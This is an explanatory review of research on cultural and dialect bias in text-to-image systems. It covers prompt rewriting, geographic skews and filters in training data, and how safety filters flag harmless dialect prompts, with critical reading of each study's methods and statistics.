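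Zhou and colleagues don't count how often each error occurred. Their scores suggest that paraphrasing alone does little damage, although they describe short prompts as especially vulnerable to it. When GPT-5 processed the SAE versions of the same prompts, the average score fell only from 77.91 to 77.58. Most of the remaining gap therefore probably comes from dialect words that GPT-5 misread or left untranslated.

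A service would also have to translate every prompt, since it can't reliably tell which ones are in a dialect. Zhou and colleagues say commercial systems use prompt revision more for safety and visual detail than for translation, partly because a misreading would affect so many users.

### Prompts that name a country

The best evidence on culture comes from *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026), which examines the rewritten prompts themselves. Its benchmark, WORLDVIEW, starts with 280 everyday subjects, 20 in each of 14 areas such as housing, work, religion and politics. Each subject has a baseline prompt in English that names no country, such as "a living room." The other versions name a country and are in a language used there, such as the Italian for "a living room in Italy."

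There are 31 pairings of a language with a country or territory. Finland, for example, is paired with Finnish and Swedish, and Switzerland with German, French and Italian. Adding the baseline gives 280 × 32 = 8,960 prompts for each system. Native speakers checked the machine translations.

Urman and colleagues tested DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Google's Imagen 4 in March 2026 and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 in April 2026. OpenAI's image API doesn't return rewrites for GPT Image models, but developers can also send a request through a separate language model and see what it writes. The team used GPT-5.4 nano for this step to save money, so their results for GPT Image 1.5 cover only that rewriter, and a larger one might behave differently.

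DALL-E 3's rewriter added the Sydney Opera House in the background and a koala in the foreground to the prompt "an opposition politician in Australia." It added the pyramids to "a person doing sports in Egypt." GPT-5.4 nano added a street of snow-dusted buildings to a prompt about a lawyer in Finland.

Adding a landmark is sometimes appropriate. In an example from *Prompt transformation*, a newer Microsoft help page, the rewrite adds the Space Needle and Mount Rainier to a request for a watercolor of the Seattle skyline. Both belong in that view, whereas a koala has no such connection to an opposition politician.

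### How far do rewrites move from the default?

Urman and colleagues call their first score markedness. It compares the embedding of the rewrite for a prompt that names a country with the embedding of the rewrite for the matching baseline prompt:

markedness = 1 − cosine(baseline rewrite, country rewrite)

If the two rewrites have a cosine similarity of 0.75, markedness is 0.25. The researchers average markedness over the 280 subjects and look at which countries change the rewrite most. They don't treat a high value as a fault, because a living room in Egypt should differ from the default.

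The United States had the lowest markedness in all three systems, at 0.21 to 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom at 0.24 to 0.35 and then Germany. Finland with Finnish prompts had the highest, up to 0.47 in DALL-E 3, with Middle Eastern and North African countries close behind. Any two systems ranked roughly 80 percent of the possible pairs in the same order.

The United States is clearly closest to the default, but the scores don't show how close without a measure of how much two rewrites of the same baseline prompt differ. Urman and colleagues don't report this, although they requested up to five DALL-E 3 pictures per prompt and could have compared the rewrites used for them.

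Language is a larger problem. Only the prompts for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and one of the two Indian sets are in English, like the baseline. The others differ from it in both language and country. GPT-5.4 nano also returned 52.6 percent of its rewrites in languages other than English, and the researchers had to machine-translate these before comparing them, which may have increased the distance further.

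Country evidently matters too, since Germany ranks closer to the default with German prompts than Australia and India do with English ones. To find out how much of Finland's 0.47 comes from naming the country and how much from using Finnish, an auditor would need two more versions of each prompt: "a lawyer" in Finnish with no country, and "a lawyer in Finland" in English.

### Measuring flattening

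The flattening score is based on the words a rewriter inserts, excluding function words, place names and named landmarks. It uses TF-IDF, a standard measure that scores a word highly if it appears often for one country and rarely for others. A word counts as distinctive if its TF-IDF score is in the top quarter for that system.

prevalence = distinctive inserted words / all different inserted words

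spread = prompts that gain at least one of the ten most distinctive words / all prompts

flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

Suppose a rewriter inserts 1,000 different words for Switzerland, 180 of which are distinctive, and adds "snow," "chalet" or another of the top ten words to 240 of the 280 prompts. Prevalence is then 0.18, spread is 0.86 and the flattening score is 0.52.

The real results for Switzerland are similar. All three Swiss sets scored above 0.48 in every system, and Finland with Swedish prompts reached 0.55 in GPT Image 1.5. In these Swiss and Nordic sets, only 15 to 22 percent of the inserted vocabulary was distinctive, but the top ten words appeared in 77 to 96 percent of the prompts. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest averages.

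Flattening was strongest in Switzerland and Finland, which are Western countries, although the abstract links it to "non-Western and non-Anglophone contexts." The pattern therefore doesn't fit a simple division between the West and everyone else.

The formula also has a flaw. Urman and colleagues write that they chose the arithmetic mean over the geometric mean to penalize imbalance between prevalence and spread. The geometric mean, the square root of their product, is the one that does this:

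| Prevalence | Spread | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The unbalanced case ranks higher under the arithmetic mean and lower under the geometric mean. Switzerland and Finland have this imbalance, so their place at the top of the ranking may depend on which mean is used. Their top ranking also conflicts with the paper's definition, which requires both components to be high. Since the cutoff selects the top quarter of scores, a typical prevalence should be about 25 percent, and theirs is lower.

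Spread alone still supports the finding that the rewriters put winter or the Alps into nearly everything. But it is biased toward words for scenery, because a rewriter can add snow or a lake to the background of almost any scene. Romania's "sarmale" (stuffed cabbage rolls) only fits scenes with food, so a country with stereotypes about food or dress may score lower without being portrayed more richly.

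### The words themselves

The paper lists the ten most distinctive words for every set. These are the top three for five of them:

| Country and language | DALL-E 3 | Imagen 4 | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, Arabic | pyramid, palm, sphinx | pyramid, koshary, palm | pyramid, palm, arab |
| Finland, Finnish | winter, snow, lake | pine, nordic, snow | nordic, snowy, winter |
| Mexico, Spanish | cactus, mariachi, sombrero | picado, papel, mariachi | picado, papel, talavera |
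| Switzerland, German | alps, chalet, alpine | alps, chalet, snow | alps, alpine, mountain |
| United States, English | skyscraper, suburban, eagle | cab, suburban, brownstone | suburban, porch, autumn |

Urman and colleagues used their own judgment to decide which words were stereotypical, and they report that the patterns recur across all three systems. Egypt's pyramids and Finland's snow do recur, but the results for Mexico are less consistent. "Sombrero" and "mariachi" are in the top ten for DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 but not for GPT Image 1.5, which more often used papel picado (cut-paper banners) and talavera pottery.

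Some of the words are wrong as well as narrow. Imagen 4's lists for Switzerland in French and Italian include lederhosen, a Bavarian costume that Gemini also drew for Switzerland in Kiden and colleagues' study. Prompt rewriting can introduce this error before the image model starts generating.

The lists also suggest that the prompt's language affects flattening less than it affects markedness. The inserted words seem to depend much more on the country than on the language. India's English and Hindi lists both contain kurtas, saris, rickshaws and marigolds, and Switzerland's lists in all three languages contain alps, snow and chalets.

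### Does rewriting cause the clichés in the pictures?

An image model might draw kangaroos for Australia even if no rewriter mentioned them. To isolate the effect of rewriting, Urman and colleagues gave the original prompts and GPT-5.4 nano's rewrites to two open models with no revision step, FLUX.2 [dev] and SDXL Lightning, a faster version of Stable Diffusion XL. They kept all other settings the same. They used only the four English-language sets because, as Holtermann and colleagues had shown, the language of a prompt can change the picture.

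A vision-language model described each picture, and the researchers checked which words became more or less common in the descriptions. The table shows some of the significant changes, as percentages of pictures. A dash means the paper lists no significant change.

| Country | Word | FLUX.2, original → rewritten | SDXL, original → rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | union (as in Union Jack) | 11.7 → 40.1 | 2.2 → 18.2 |
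| United Kingdom | rain | 0 → 8.8 | — |
| Australia | desert | 0 → 14.3 | 1.5 → 9.6 |
| Australia | opus (apparently a garbled "opera," from the Opera House) | 1.8 → 11.0 | 1.1 → 7.7 |
| United States | suburban | 1.8 → 12.9 | — |
| India | kurta | 7.8 → 16.7 | — |
| India | unpaved | — | 6.7 → 0 |

After prompt rewriting, FLUX.2 was more than three times as likely to include a Union Jack in a British scene, and SDXL was about eight times as likely. Because only the text of the prompt changed, this is strong evidence that rewriting adds clichés.

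However, the test provides little evidence about non-Western countries. Of the 26 significant increases the paper lists across the two models, eleven concern the United Kingdom, eleven Australia, three the United States and one India. Both image models already drew bindis, dhotis or curry for India from the original prompts, so rewriting had less to add. Rewriting also removed unpaved streets from SDXL's pictures of India, so it may have replaced a stereotype of poverty with one of marigolds and festivals. Some of the increases aren't cultural, such as more sunsets in SDXL's pictures of Australia and the United States.

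The markedness scores are weaker evidence than these word counts. In FLUX.2, rewriting raised the median score more for the United States (from 0.529 to 0.627) than for India (from 0.692 to 0.743). A rewriter that added random details would also make the pictures less alike. For instance, Imagen 4's rewriter turned the baseline prompt "a couple" into a description of a man and a woman embracing on a beach at sunset, and any other couple will look different from that one.

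Flattening rose most for the United Kingdom, by 34 percent in SDXL and 52 percent in FLUX.2. It rose by less than 7 percent for India and the United States in both models. (Several of these scores exceed 1, which is impossible for an average of two shares. The researchers seem to have added the components here without halving the sum, but this doesn't affect the percentages.)

An auditor could have tested the effect of rewriting more directly within one commercial system, by comparing Imagen 4 with and without its own rewriter. Urman and colleagues say that users typically can't disable prompt revision, and Microsoft confirms this for DALL-E 3 on Azure. But Google's *Use prompt rewriter* shows that developers could switch it off for Imagen 4.

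The chance to do so has probably passed. Google announced in *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* that it would shut down all Imagen models as early as August 17, 2026, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed December 1 as the shutdown date for GPT Image 1.5. Urman and colleagues had also planned to audit xAI's generator, but around March 2026 the company's API began returning an empty field instead of the rewritten prompt.

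### The Swiss test

Urman and colleagues extended the experiment to Switzerland to test whether the result holds outside English. They made pictures from three versions of each prompt: a translation into German, French or Italian; the English prompt with "in Switzerland" added; and GPT-5.4 nano's rewrite of that English prompt. They then measured how much the descriptions of these pictures differed from descriptions of the pictures made from the unrevised English baseline.

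They report a median distance from the English prompt to its rewrite of 0.78 in SDXL and 0.69 in FLUX.2. For the whole step from the translated prompt to the rewrite, the median is 0.85 to 0.89 in SDXL and 0.71 to 0.75 in FLUX.2. They conclude that the effect of rewriting adds to the effect of language.

These numbers only partly support that conclusion. The paper gives no distance for the change of language alone, or for the English prompt before rewriting. In the main experiment, pictures from unrevised prompts already had median distances of 0.53 to 0.78, so we can't tell from a distance of 0.78 how much the rewriter contributed. The rewriter also received only English prompts in this test, whereas in the main audit it rewrote German, French and Italian ones.

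The image models may simply have been worse at following the translated prompts. *When Cultures Meet* found that English prompts consistently got higher match scores than prompts in other languages, and Urman and colleagues acknowledge that they kept pictures that didn't show what the prompt described.

The added words are more informative than the distances. Rewriting introduced "lederhosen" and "fondue," while the change of language introduced words such as "billboard" and "stovetop." At least for Switzerland, the clichés seem to come from the rewriter rather than the change of language.

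### When added detail helps

Rewriting can also supply information an image model lacks. *Culture-TRIP* has a language model add cultural context and visual details to a prompt, score the result on five criteria and revise it using the feedback. It stops when the total score exceeds 40 points or after five rounds. In the paper's examples, Stable Diffusion 2 drew a masala dabba (an Indian spice box) better from the refined prompt. Refinement made no significant difference for pho or Chicago's Willis Tower, which the model could already draw.

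These are selected examples, but they suggest that added detail helps when it describes what the user requested, as with the spice box. The koala added to a politician's portrait only signals the country, which the prompt had already named.

### Instructions inside open models

Open models can also come with hidden instructions. Some recent image generators process the prompt with a language model whose system prompt instructs it to interpret and expand what the user writes. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) found that these generators matched prompts better than older designs but showed larger demographic skews, and that Qwen-Image was the most biased model tested.

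That comparison can't isolate the effect of the system prompt, because the generators differ in many other ways. The researchers therefore also ran the same models without it. Neutral prompts then had weaker associations with gender in the text embeddings, and the text decoded from the models contained fewer words related to demographic bias.

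## How much of the bias comes from training data?

The two open models that Urman and colleagues tested drew some clichés for India even from the original prompts, so the models must have learned those clichés during training rather than gotten them from prompt rewriting. Training data can cause this kind of bias because the web may contain few examples of a dialect or culture, and developers may discard some of those few when they filter the data.

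Most of the evidence is correlational. Researchers count what a dataset contains and compare the counts with what models produce. A few have trained the same model on different data, which is the only way to show directly that the data caused a difference.

### How rare are dialect words in training text?

Zhou and colleagues looked for their dialect words in two large public datasets. LAION-2B consists of English image captions from the web, and mC4 consists of text from web pages in 101 languages. For a word with only one meaning, they calculated its share of all mentions of the concept:

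share of mentions = f(dialect word) / [f(SAE word) + f(dialect word)]

Here f is the number of times a word appears. If three of a dataset's 100 mentions of eggplants used the word "brinjal", the share would be 0.03.

This doesn't work for a word like "whip," which is common in captions but rarely means a car. For ambiguous words, the researchers read examples from the data and labeled the meaning of each one:

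dialect sense rate = dialect uses / (dialect uses + SAE uses)

They averaged both measures over the words in each dialect. The table also gives Stable Diffusion XL's dialect drop on concise prompts.

| Dialect | Share of mentions, LAION-2B | Share of mentions, mC4 | Dialect sense rate, LAION-2B | Dialect sense rate, mC4 | Stable Diffusion XL's drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 7.95% |
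| AAE | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 23.37% |
| Singaporean | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 22.17% |
| Indian | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 38.74% |
| Chicano | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 41.22% |

Zhou and colleagues call a dataset balanced if it scores 0.50 on both measures. Even a representative sample of the web would score well below that, because speakers of Indian English also write "eggplant," and they are only some of the people who write about eggplants in English. The differences between dialects are therefore more informative than the distance from 0.50.

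The sense rates are less informative than the shares. Three dialects score 0.00, even though Stable Diffusion XL's drop on Singaporean English is only about half its drop on Chicano English. The paper also doesn't report how many examples the researchers labeled, so it is hard to tell how rare a sense must be to score zero.

### Does rarity explain the drops?

The order of the dialects is nearly the same for the LAION-2B shares as for the drops. Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on this:

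ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / [n × (n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of dialects, and d is the difference between a dialect's two ranks. Ranking the shares from highest to lowest and the drops from smallest to largest gives the same order, except that AAE and Singaporean English swap places. Each of those two has a squared difference of 1, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

Five dialects can be ranked in 120 different orders. Five of these orders would give a correlation of 0.9 or more, and another five would give −0.9 or less. If every order is equally likely, the two-sided p-value is 10/120, or about 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Zhou and colleagues say that their analysis shows a correlation, but they don't calculate a coefficient.

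The video model Wan 2.1 is a useful check because its text encoder was trained on mC4 itself. The other image models would add little, since they all received the same words. On concise prompts, the correlation between the mC4 shares and Wan 2.1's drops is only 0.1. Singaporean English has the largest drop and Chicano English the second smallest, the reverse of what we would expect from their shares. On detailed prompts, the correlation is 0.9 again. With five data points, a strong correlation can disappear when a couple of dialects change places.

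For most of the other models, LAION-2B is a stand-in for the actual training data. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL both use a text encoder from OpenAI, which has never released the encoder's training data. Stable Diffusion XL has a second encoder trained on LAION data, so LAION-2B is a closer but still partial match for that model.

Even a perfect correlation wouldn't prove that rarity causes the drops, because the dialects differ in other ways, such as how many of their words have a competing meaning in SAE. Comparing individual words would be a much stronger test. If "brinjal" is rarer than "loo" and also causes a larger drop, and the same pattern holds across hundreds of words, the difference is unlikely to come from another feature of Indian English. The researchers had the word counts and picture scores, but the paper reports only averages for each dialect.

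The best evidence that training data causes the bias is that retraining Stable Diffusion 1.5's text encoder closed most of the gap between dialect and Standard American English prompts. The encoder evidently hadn't learned the dialect words but could learn them from examples. However, the retraining directly matched the embeddings of each dialect prompt and its Standard American English equivalent, and ordinary captions containing the words might teach them less efficiently.

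### Where the pictures come from

In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) analyzed English captions from three training datasets: Re-LAION (a cleaned version of LAION), DataComp-1B and Conceptual Captions 12M. The team, which included three researchers from the earlier 27-country survey of houses, kitchens and weddings, took up to a million captions per dataset for each of 20 common subjects, such as houses, roads and wedding dresses.

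Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash picked out the place names in each caption, looked them up in a geographical database and assigned a country, which matters for names like Cambridge that could be in Britain or the United States. On 5,000 captions the researchers labeled by hand, the method had a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.93. A separate classifier removed pictures that didn't show the subject, since a caption about a house may accompany a photograph of its owners.

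The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48 percent of captions with an identifiable location, while all of Africa accounted for 3.8 percent and South America for 1.8 percent. In Re-LAION, a country's number of pictures had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the size of its economy but only 0.26 with its population.

Counting only country names gives a different result. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) did this for an earlier LAION dataset and found that China appeared most often, in about 1.8 million captions. The method misses captions that mention Texas but not the United States, and it presumably counts a caption for a plate "made in China" toward China. Only 23 percent of the pictures with "China" in the caption showed a person.

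Captions without a location, which make up more than half of each dataset, are a larger problem for explaining the American default. In Re-LAION, 83 percent of captions about kitchens and 85 percent of those about living rooms give no location, compared with 17 percent of those about hotels. A prompt such as "a kitchen" most resembles these captions. Many may come from Americans who saw no need to say where their kitchen was, but Basu and colleagues could not reliably locate the pictures without using the text.

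A country with more hotels can fairly appear in more captions about hotels, so the researchers compared the captions for eight subjects, including roads, hotels and mountains, with statistics on where these things are. They called a country underrepresented if its share in the data was less than two thirds of its real share, and overrepresented if it was at least one and a half times as large. On average, 34 percent of countries were underrepresented in Re-LAION and 32 percent were overrepresented. The United States was consistently overrepresented, while Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti were often underrepresented.

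Countries with more pictures in the training data don't always have more varied ones. Norway appears more often than Mexico in Re-LAION, but its pictures are less diverse and mostly show mountains, scenic views and bridges. Across countries, the number of pictures and their variety had an average rank correlation of 0.54. This might help explain why models also show little variety in their images of some rich countries that appear often online.

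### Who took the photographs?

A dataset can contain plenty of pictures of a country and still show it mainly as visitors see it. *REVISE* (2020), a tool for finding bias in image datasets, tests for this by measuring how often the text attached to a photograph is in a language other than the country's own. In YFCC100M, a collection from the photo-sharing site Flickr, it found that a large share of the text was in a foreign language for many African and Asian countries with few photographs, which suggests that tourists took many of the pictures.

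The language of a photo's tags is only a rough guide to whether the photographer was local. English is an official language in Kenya, so this test would count a British visitor's safari photographs as local. It would also count a Moroccan who writes English tags to reach more viewers as a tourist. The developers tried to improve the classification by also using the content of the tags, then compared locals' and tourists' pictures with an image classifier and found no notable visual difference. The tourist finding is therefore good evidence about who photographs a country, but this study doesn't show that having more tourists among the photographers distorts what the pictures contain.

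A later Google DeepMind study, described below, gives an example of such a distortion. The researchers examined Crossmodal-3600, a set of photographs chosen to represent the regions where 36 languages are spoken, and concluded that tourists had probably taken most of the non-Western ones. Of the 100 pictures from the Arab world, 12 showed cars. Crossmodal-3600 is a test set rather than training data, and the researchers judged who had taken the photographs only by looking at them.

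Captions also matter because the same word can mean different things in different regions. In YFCC100M, photographs from East Asia tagged "dish" mostly show food, while those from elsewhere more often show plates or satellite dishes. A model that learns mainly from one region's captions will learn that region's meaning. The words "whip" and "kicks" present the same problem.

### What do filters remove?

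Before training, developers remove spam, broken text and captions that don't fit their pictures from the data they collect, usually with an automatic filter that scores each item for "quality." The scores depend on the data the filter was trained on.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter that OpenAI used for the language model GPT-3. The filter is a simple classifier trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from a random sample of web pages. They ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher.

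Each of these effects was small. Doubling an area's home values, for example, went with a rise of about one percentage point in the average score, and all the school and area characteristics together explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools. The subject of an article mattered more, with opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring about 35 points higher than those about food. The filter also scored reliable and unreliable news sites about the same, so it was measuring how much a text resembles professional writing rather than its quality.

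Zhou and colleagues cite this study by Gururangan and colleagues for the claim that filters can exclude dialects other than American and British English. The study didn't measure dialect, but the claim is plausible because the filter also penalized "I" and "you," which are common in informal writing. The filter selected text for a language model, so it could affect an image generator only indirectly, for instance if the generator's text encoder had learned from text filtered this way.

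The standard filter for image datasets uses a CLIP model to compare each picture with its caption, and discards the pair if their cosine similarity is too low (below 0.28 for LAION-2B). This could disproportionately remove captions that contain dialect words. Suppose CLIP gives a photograph of eggplants a similarity of 0.31 with "fresh eggplant" but only 0.24 with "fresh brinjal," because it hasn't learned the second word. The filter would keep the first caption and discard the second, leaving even fewer examples of "brinjal" for the next model to learn from.

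In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) measured what this kind of filter removes from CommonPool, the collection behind DataComp-1B. They applied it to 12.8 million pairs and kept the 30 percent with the highest similarity. In a random sample of 100,000 pairs, 35.5 percent of the captions were in English, and 48 percent of those passed. These figures imply that English made up about 57 percent of the captions that remained, and that only about a fifth of the captions in other languages passed. Captions in Spanish, Dutch and French passed more often than those in most non-Western languages.

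The filter also removed a larger share of pictures from websites with non-Western country domains than from Western ones. The researchers call the general pattern "exclusion amplification," because the filter tends to remove more from groups that were already rare. Language accounts for part of the gap between Western and non-Western sites, which was smaller and sometimes disappeared when the researchers looked only at English captions.

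Hong and colleagues caution that a low pass rate may partly reflect poor captions, because some sites describe pictures better than others. They didn't test dialect words or train a model on the filtered and unfiltered data. They also left out DataComp's earlier step of removing text that classifiers flag as toxic, although they mention previous research in which hate speech detectors were more likely to flag text by African Americans.

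The figures from Zhou and colleagues offer a rough check on whether the CLIP filter is the main reason dialect words are rare. Dialect words are no more common in mC4 than in LAION-2B, even though only LAION-2B went through such a filter. mC4 consists of web pages, which have no paired images for CLIP to compare with the text. This suggests that the words were already scarce on the web, but it isn't conclusive because captions and web pages are different kinds of text. Counting dialect words in CommonPool before and after filtering would settle the question.

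### Training with and without the English filter

The strongest evidence that filtering causes cultural bias comes from *No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024), the Google DeepMind study mentioned above. Many developers keep only images with English captions, and the images they discard come from a different mix of regions. In Re-LAION, South America accounts for 26.4 percent of the Spanish captions with a location, about 15 times its share in the English datasets.

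Pouget and colleagues trained SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, on three versions of the same web data: one with only the English captions, one with captions in every language, and one with all captions translated into English. To account for chance, they trained three models per version, each on 10 billion image-caption pairs. The models then identified pictures by choosing the label whose embedding was closest to the picture's. The table shows the percentage that models trained on each version got right.

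| Test | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household items in 63 countries | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| Everyday objects in six world regions | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| ImageNet, a standard test with mostly Western pictures | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |

The model trained only on English data misidentified the Milad Tower in Tehran as Toronto's CN Tower. But it scored highest on ImageNet, so a developer who relied on that test would have concluded that filtering out other languages improved the model.

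The three versions had the same design and the same amount of training, so the data must have caused the differences. Adding other languages without translating them helped much less, partly because the labels in these tests were in English. Translation hardly mattered when the researchers tested only the part of the model that processes pictures. Given 25 example pictures per country, the English-only version correctly named the country in a new picture 23 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for each of the other two.

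On the household items, the English-only model was right 62.4 percent of the time for the richest homes and 29.9 percent for the poorest, a gap of 32.5 points. Dropping the language filter and translating captions from all languages narrowed the gap to 27.4 points, a reduction of about a sixth. The remaining gap must have causes other than the filter, such as a shortage of pictures of poor households anywhere on the web.

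The damage from English-only training may be reversible. A model that spent the last third of its training on translated global data reached 49.2 percent accuracy on landmarks, almost the same as a model that used that data throughout. The paper says that later training on global data doesn't make up for English-only training, but its results support this only for a short final phase, after which accuracy was 46.2 percent.

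All of these tests measure recognition. A model that can't recognize the Milad Tower probably can't help a generator draw it, but the study didn't generate pictures to check. No published experiment appears to have trained an image generator on the same web data with and without a language or CLIP filter. It is also unclear how far these findings apply to the leading models of 2026. Basu and colleagues point out that the developers of prominent models such as DALL-E and Imagen keep their training data private.

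### Models can be narrower than their data

Some bias remains even when the training data are varied. Basu and colleagues compared the pictures in Re-LAION with the output of Stable Diffusion 1.3, which was trained on LAION images with English captions. They generated 250 pictures for each subject and country from prompts such as "photo of a car in India." The real pictures were on average 2.7 times as diverse as the generated ones, as measured by the Vendi score.

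They also measured precision, the share of generated pictures that closely resemble some real picture, and recall, the share of real pictures that closely resemble some generated one. Precision was moderate to high, while recall was close to zero. The model drew fairly realistic pictures but covered almost none of the variety in its training data. In their examples, it tended to draw old, dilapidated cars for India, although the real photographs included many kinds of car. They saw much less of this for the United States.

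Part of the difference comes from the prompts. The researchers used one short phrase for every picture, while the real captions in the comparison, though also short, were all worded differently. More varied prompts would have produced more varied pictures. But the repeated phrasing can't easily explain why the model generated dilapidated cars for one country and not the other.

Smith and colleagues cite a study with a similar result for gender, in which women made up about 25 percent of the engineers in the training data but only about 10 percent of those the model drew. They attribute such amplification to the image generator's tendency to produce the most probable version of whatever the prompt describes. The comparison may exaggerate the effect if captions mention gender mainly when the engineer is a woman, because a model could then learn to draw women for "female engineer" and men for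 "engineer." Either way, adding more pictures of women engineers or new Indian cars to the training data may not be enough to change what the model draws by default.

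## Do safety filters treat dialects and cultures equally?

Safety filters also learn from data, usually text or pictures that people have labeled harmful or harmless, and those labels can be biased too. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a paper on automated moderation, describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which models trained on widely used hate speech datasets were up to two times more likely to label tweets in African American English (AAE) offensive. The labelers contributed to the bias, since they called fewer tweets offensive when the researchers told them the likely dialect. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested a popular toxicity model, which scored AAE text as 1.8 times more toxic on average than text in Standard American English (SAE).

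A prompt filter exists to prevent harmful pictures. "A lil dog" and "a little dog" describe the same harmless picture, so a filter should treat them alike. Moderating tweets is different because people can reasonably object to the wording itself.

### Five safety tools, five dialects

Kim and colleagues tested whether filters do this in *Not Safe for All*, published in August 2026. They combined their 2,400 harmless prompts, which describe animals, food, home scenes, people, landscapes and vehicles, with 2,216 from a benchmark of harmful prompts, for a total of 4,616 in SAE. GPT-5.4 translated each prompt into AAE and Chicano, Indian, Singaporean and Jamaican English, adding 23,080 dialect prompts.

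The researchers ran the prompts through three text filters and two guardrails:

- NSFW-T, an open classifier, estimates the probability that a prompt is unsafe and flags it above 0.5.
- LatentGuard flags a prompt if its embedding is too close to those of known harmful concepts.
- OpenAI's Moderation API, a commercial service, scores text for several kinds of harm.
- PromptGuard doesn't classify prompts. It adds a learned safety component to the embedding of every prompt.
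- Safe Latent Diffusion steers the image generator away from harmful content while it removes noise.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that a filter flags. The table gives it in percent for the three text filters.

| Dialect | NSFW-T | LatentGuard | OpenAI Moderation API |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 15.58 | 3.79 | 0.21 |
| AAE | 32.37 | 8.08 | 0.09 |
| Chicano | 43.75 | 2.83 | 0.21 |
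| Indian | 15.70 | 1.29 | 0.17 |
| Singaporean | 21.29 | 8.62 | 0.25 |
| Jamaican | 8.04 | 6.46 | 0.17 |

NSFW-T flagged 374 of the 2,400 harmless prompts in SAE and 1,050 in Chicano English. It scored a description of a passenger train at dusk 0.15 in SAE and 0.93 in Chicano English. But it flagged Jamaican English about half as often as SAE, so it doesn't penalize every dialect.

OpenAI's Moderation API flagged about five of the harmless SAE prompts and between two and six in each dialect, which is no measurable difference. The largest gap comes from a filter that wrongly flags almost one in six harmless prompts even in SAE. Kim and colleagues couldn't test the filters inside commercial image generators, and the Moderation API is their closest substitute.

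Some filters also miss more harmful content in dialect than in SAE, which can leave people less protected. The paper describes LatentGuard as "over-flagging" harmful prompts in dialect, but flagging a harmful prompt is correct.

### What the typo test rules out

A filter might flag dialect simply because the text looks unfamiliar. To test this, the researchers added random typos to each SAE prompt by replacing, deleting or swapping letters. They adjusted the number of typos until the prompt's CLIP embedding had moved about as far from the original as the dialect version's had. If a filter objects to any unusual text, the typos should raise its false positive rate about as much as the dialect does. The researchers subtract one effect from the other:

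bias gap = change caused by dialect − change caused by typos

Chicano English raised NSFW-T's false positive rate by 28.17 percentage points, while the matching typos lowered it by 0.12, a bias gap of 28.29 points. The gap for AAE is 16.76 points. Typos never changed this filter's rate by more than about half a point, so general unfamiliarity doesn't explain its errors.

For LatentGuard, by contrast, typos alone raised the false positive rate by 2.5 to 5.2 points, about as much as dialect did or more. The bias gap is only 1.2 points for AAE and 1.4 for Singaporean English, and it is negative for the other three dialects. Typos account for most of LatentGuard's extra false positives, although the paper says they cause "negligible shifts."

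The test has a weakness even for NSFW-T. The researchers matched the typos to the dialects using CLIP embeddings, but NSFW-T uses a different language model, DistilBERT. A change that is large in CLIP's embeddings might be small in DistilBERT's. This could explain some of the difference between typos and dialect, but probably not 28 points.

Kim and colleagues also argue that unfamiliar grammar doesn't trigger the filters, because Indian English had almost no effect on NSFW-T. But Indian English is a poor test of this claim because, by their own description, it keeps the grammar of SAE and differs mainly in vocabulary and pronunciation.

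### Dialect or slang?

Unlike the typos, which changed only spelling, the translations often made the prompts more casual. In the train prompt, "headlights and interior lights glowing" became "headlights and inside lights all glowing and stuff." The phrase "and stuff" is not particular to Chicano English. GPT-5.4 also added it to an AAE prompt about a boy on a skateboard and described his jump as "sick," and the NSFW-T score rose from 0.05 to 0.92.

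The filter's training may explain why tone matters so much. The developer michellejieli describes what appears to be the same model in *Fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa-base for NSFW Classification*. It was trained on 14,317 Reddit posts to detect text that is "inappropriate and unprofessional." A filter trained to find unprofessional writing could easily flag "lil" and "and stuff" whatever the prompt describes.

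This would still be unfair to people who write informally, and speakers of some dialects may do so more often than others. But if the translator added slang that Chicano English speakers wouldn't type, the 43.75 percent rate overstates how often the filter would flag their prompts.

The researchers checked the translations by having another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, translate every dialect prompt back into SAE. An automatic judge found that the result had the same content as the original in 98.46 percent of pairs. This is good evidence that the translations didn't add harmful content, but it can't detect added slang, because translating back into SAE would remove it. The harmless Chicano prompts, which have the highest false positive rate in the audit, also scored lowest on this check, at 93.2 percent.

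The audit shows that NSFW-T reacts to what GPT-5.4 writes when asked for a dialect, but it only suggests how the filter would treat people who speak that dialect. Testing a few hundred prompts written by speakers of each dialect would settle the question.

### Guardrails that change the picture

PromptGuard and Safe Latent Diffusion don't flag prompts, so they have no false positive rate. The researchers instead generated each picture with and without the guardrail, starting from the same random noise. They used CLIP to compare both pictures with the SAE prompt and counted the guarded picture as over-censored if its cosine similarity was more than 0.1 lower than the other's. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts affected.

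| Dialect | PromptGuard | Safe Latent Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 20.17 | 0.96 |
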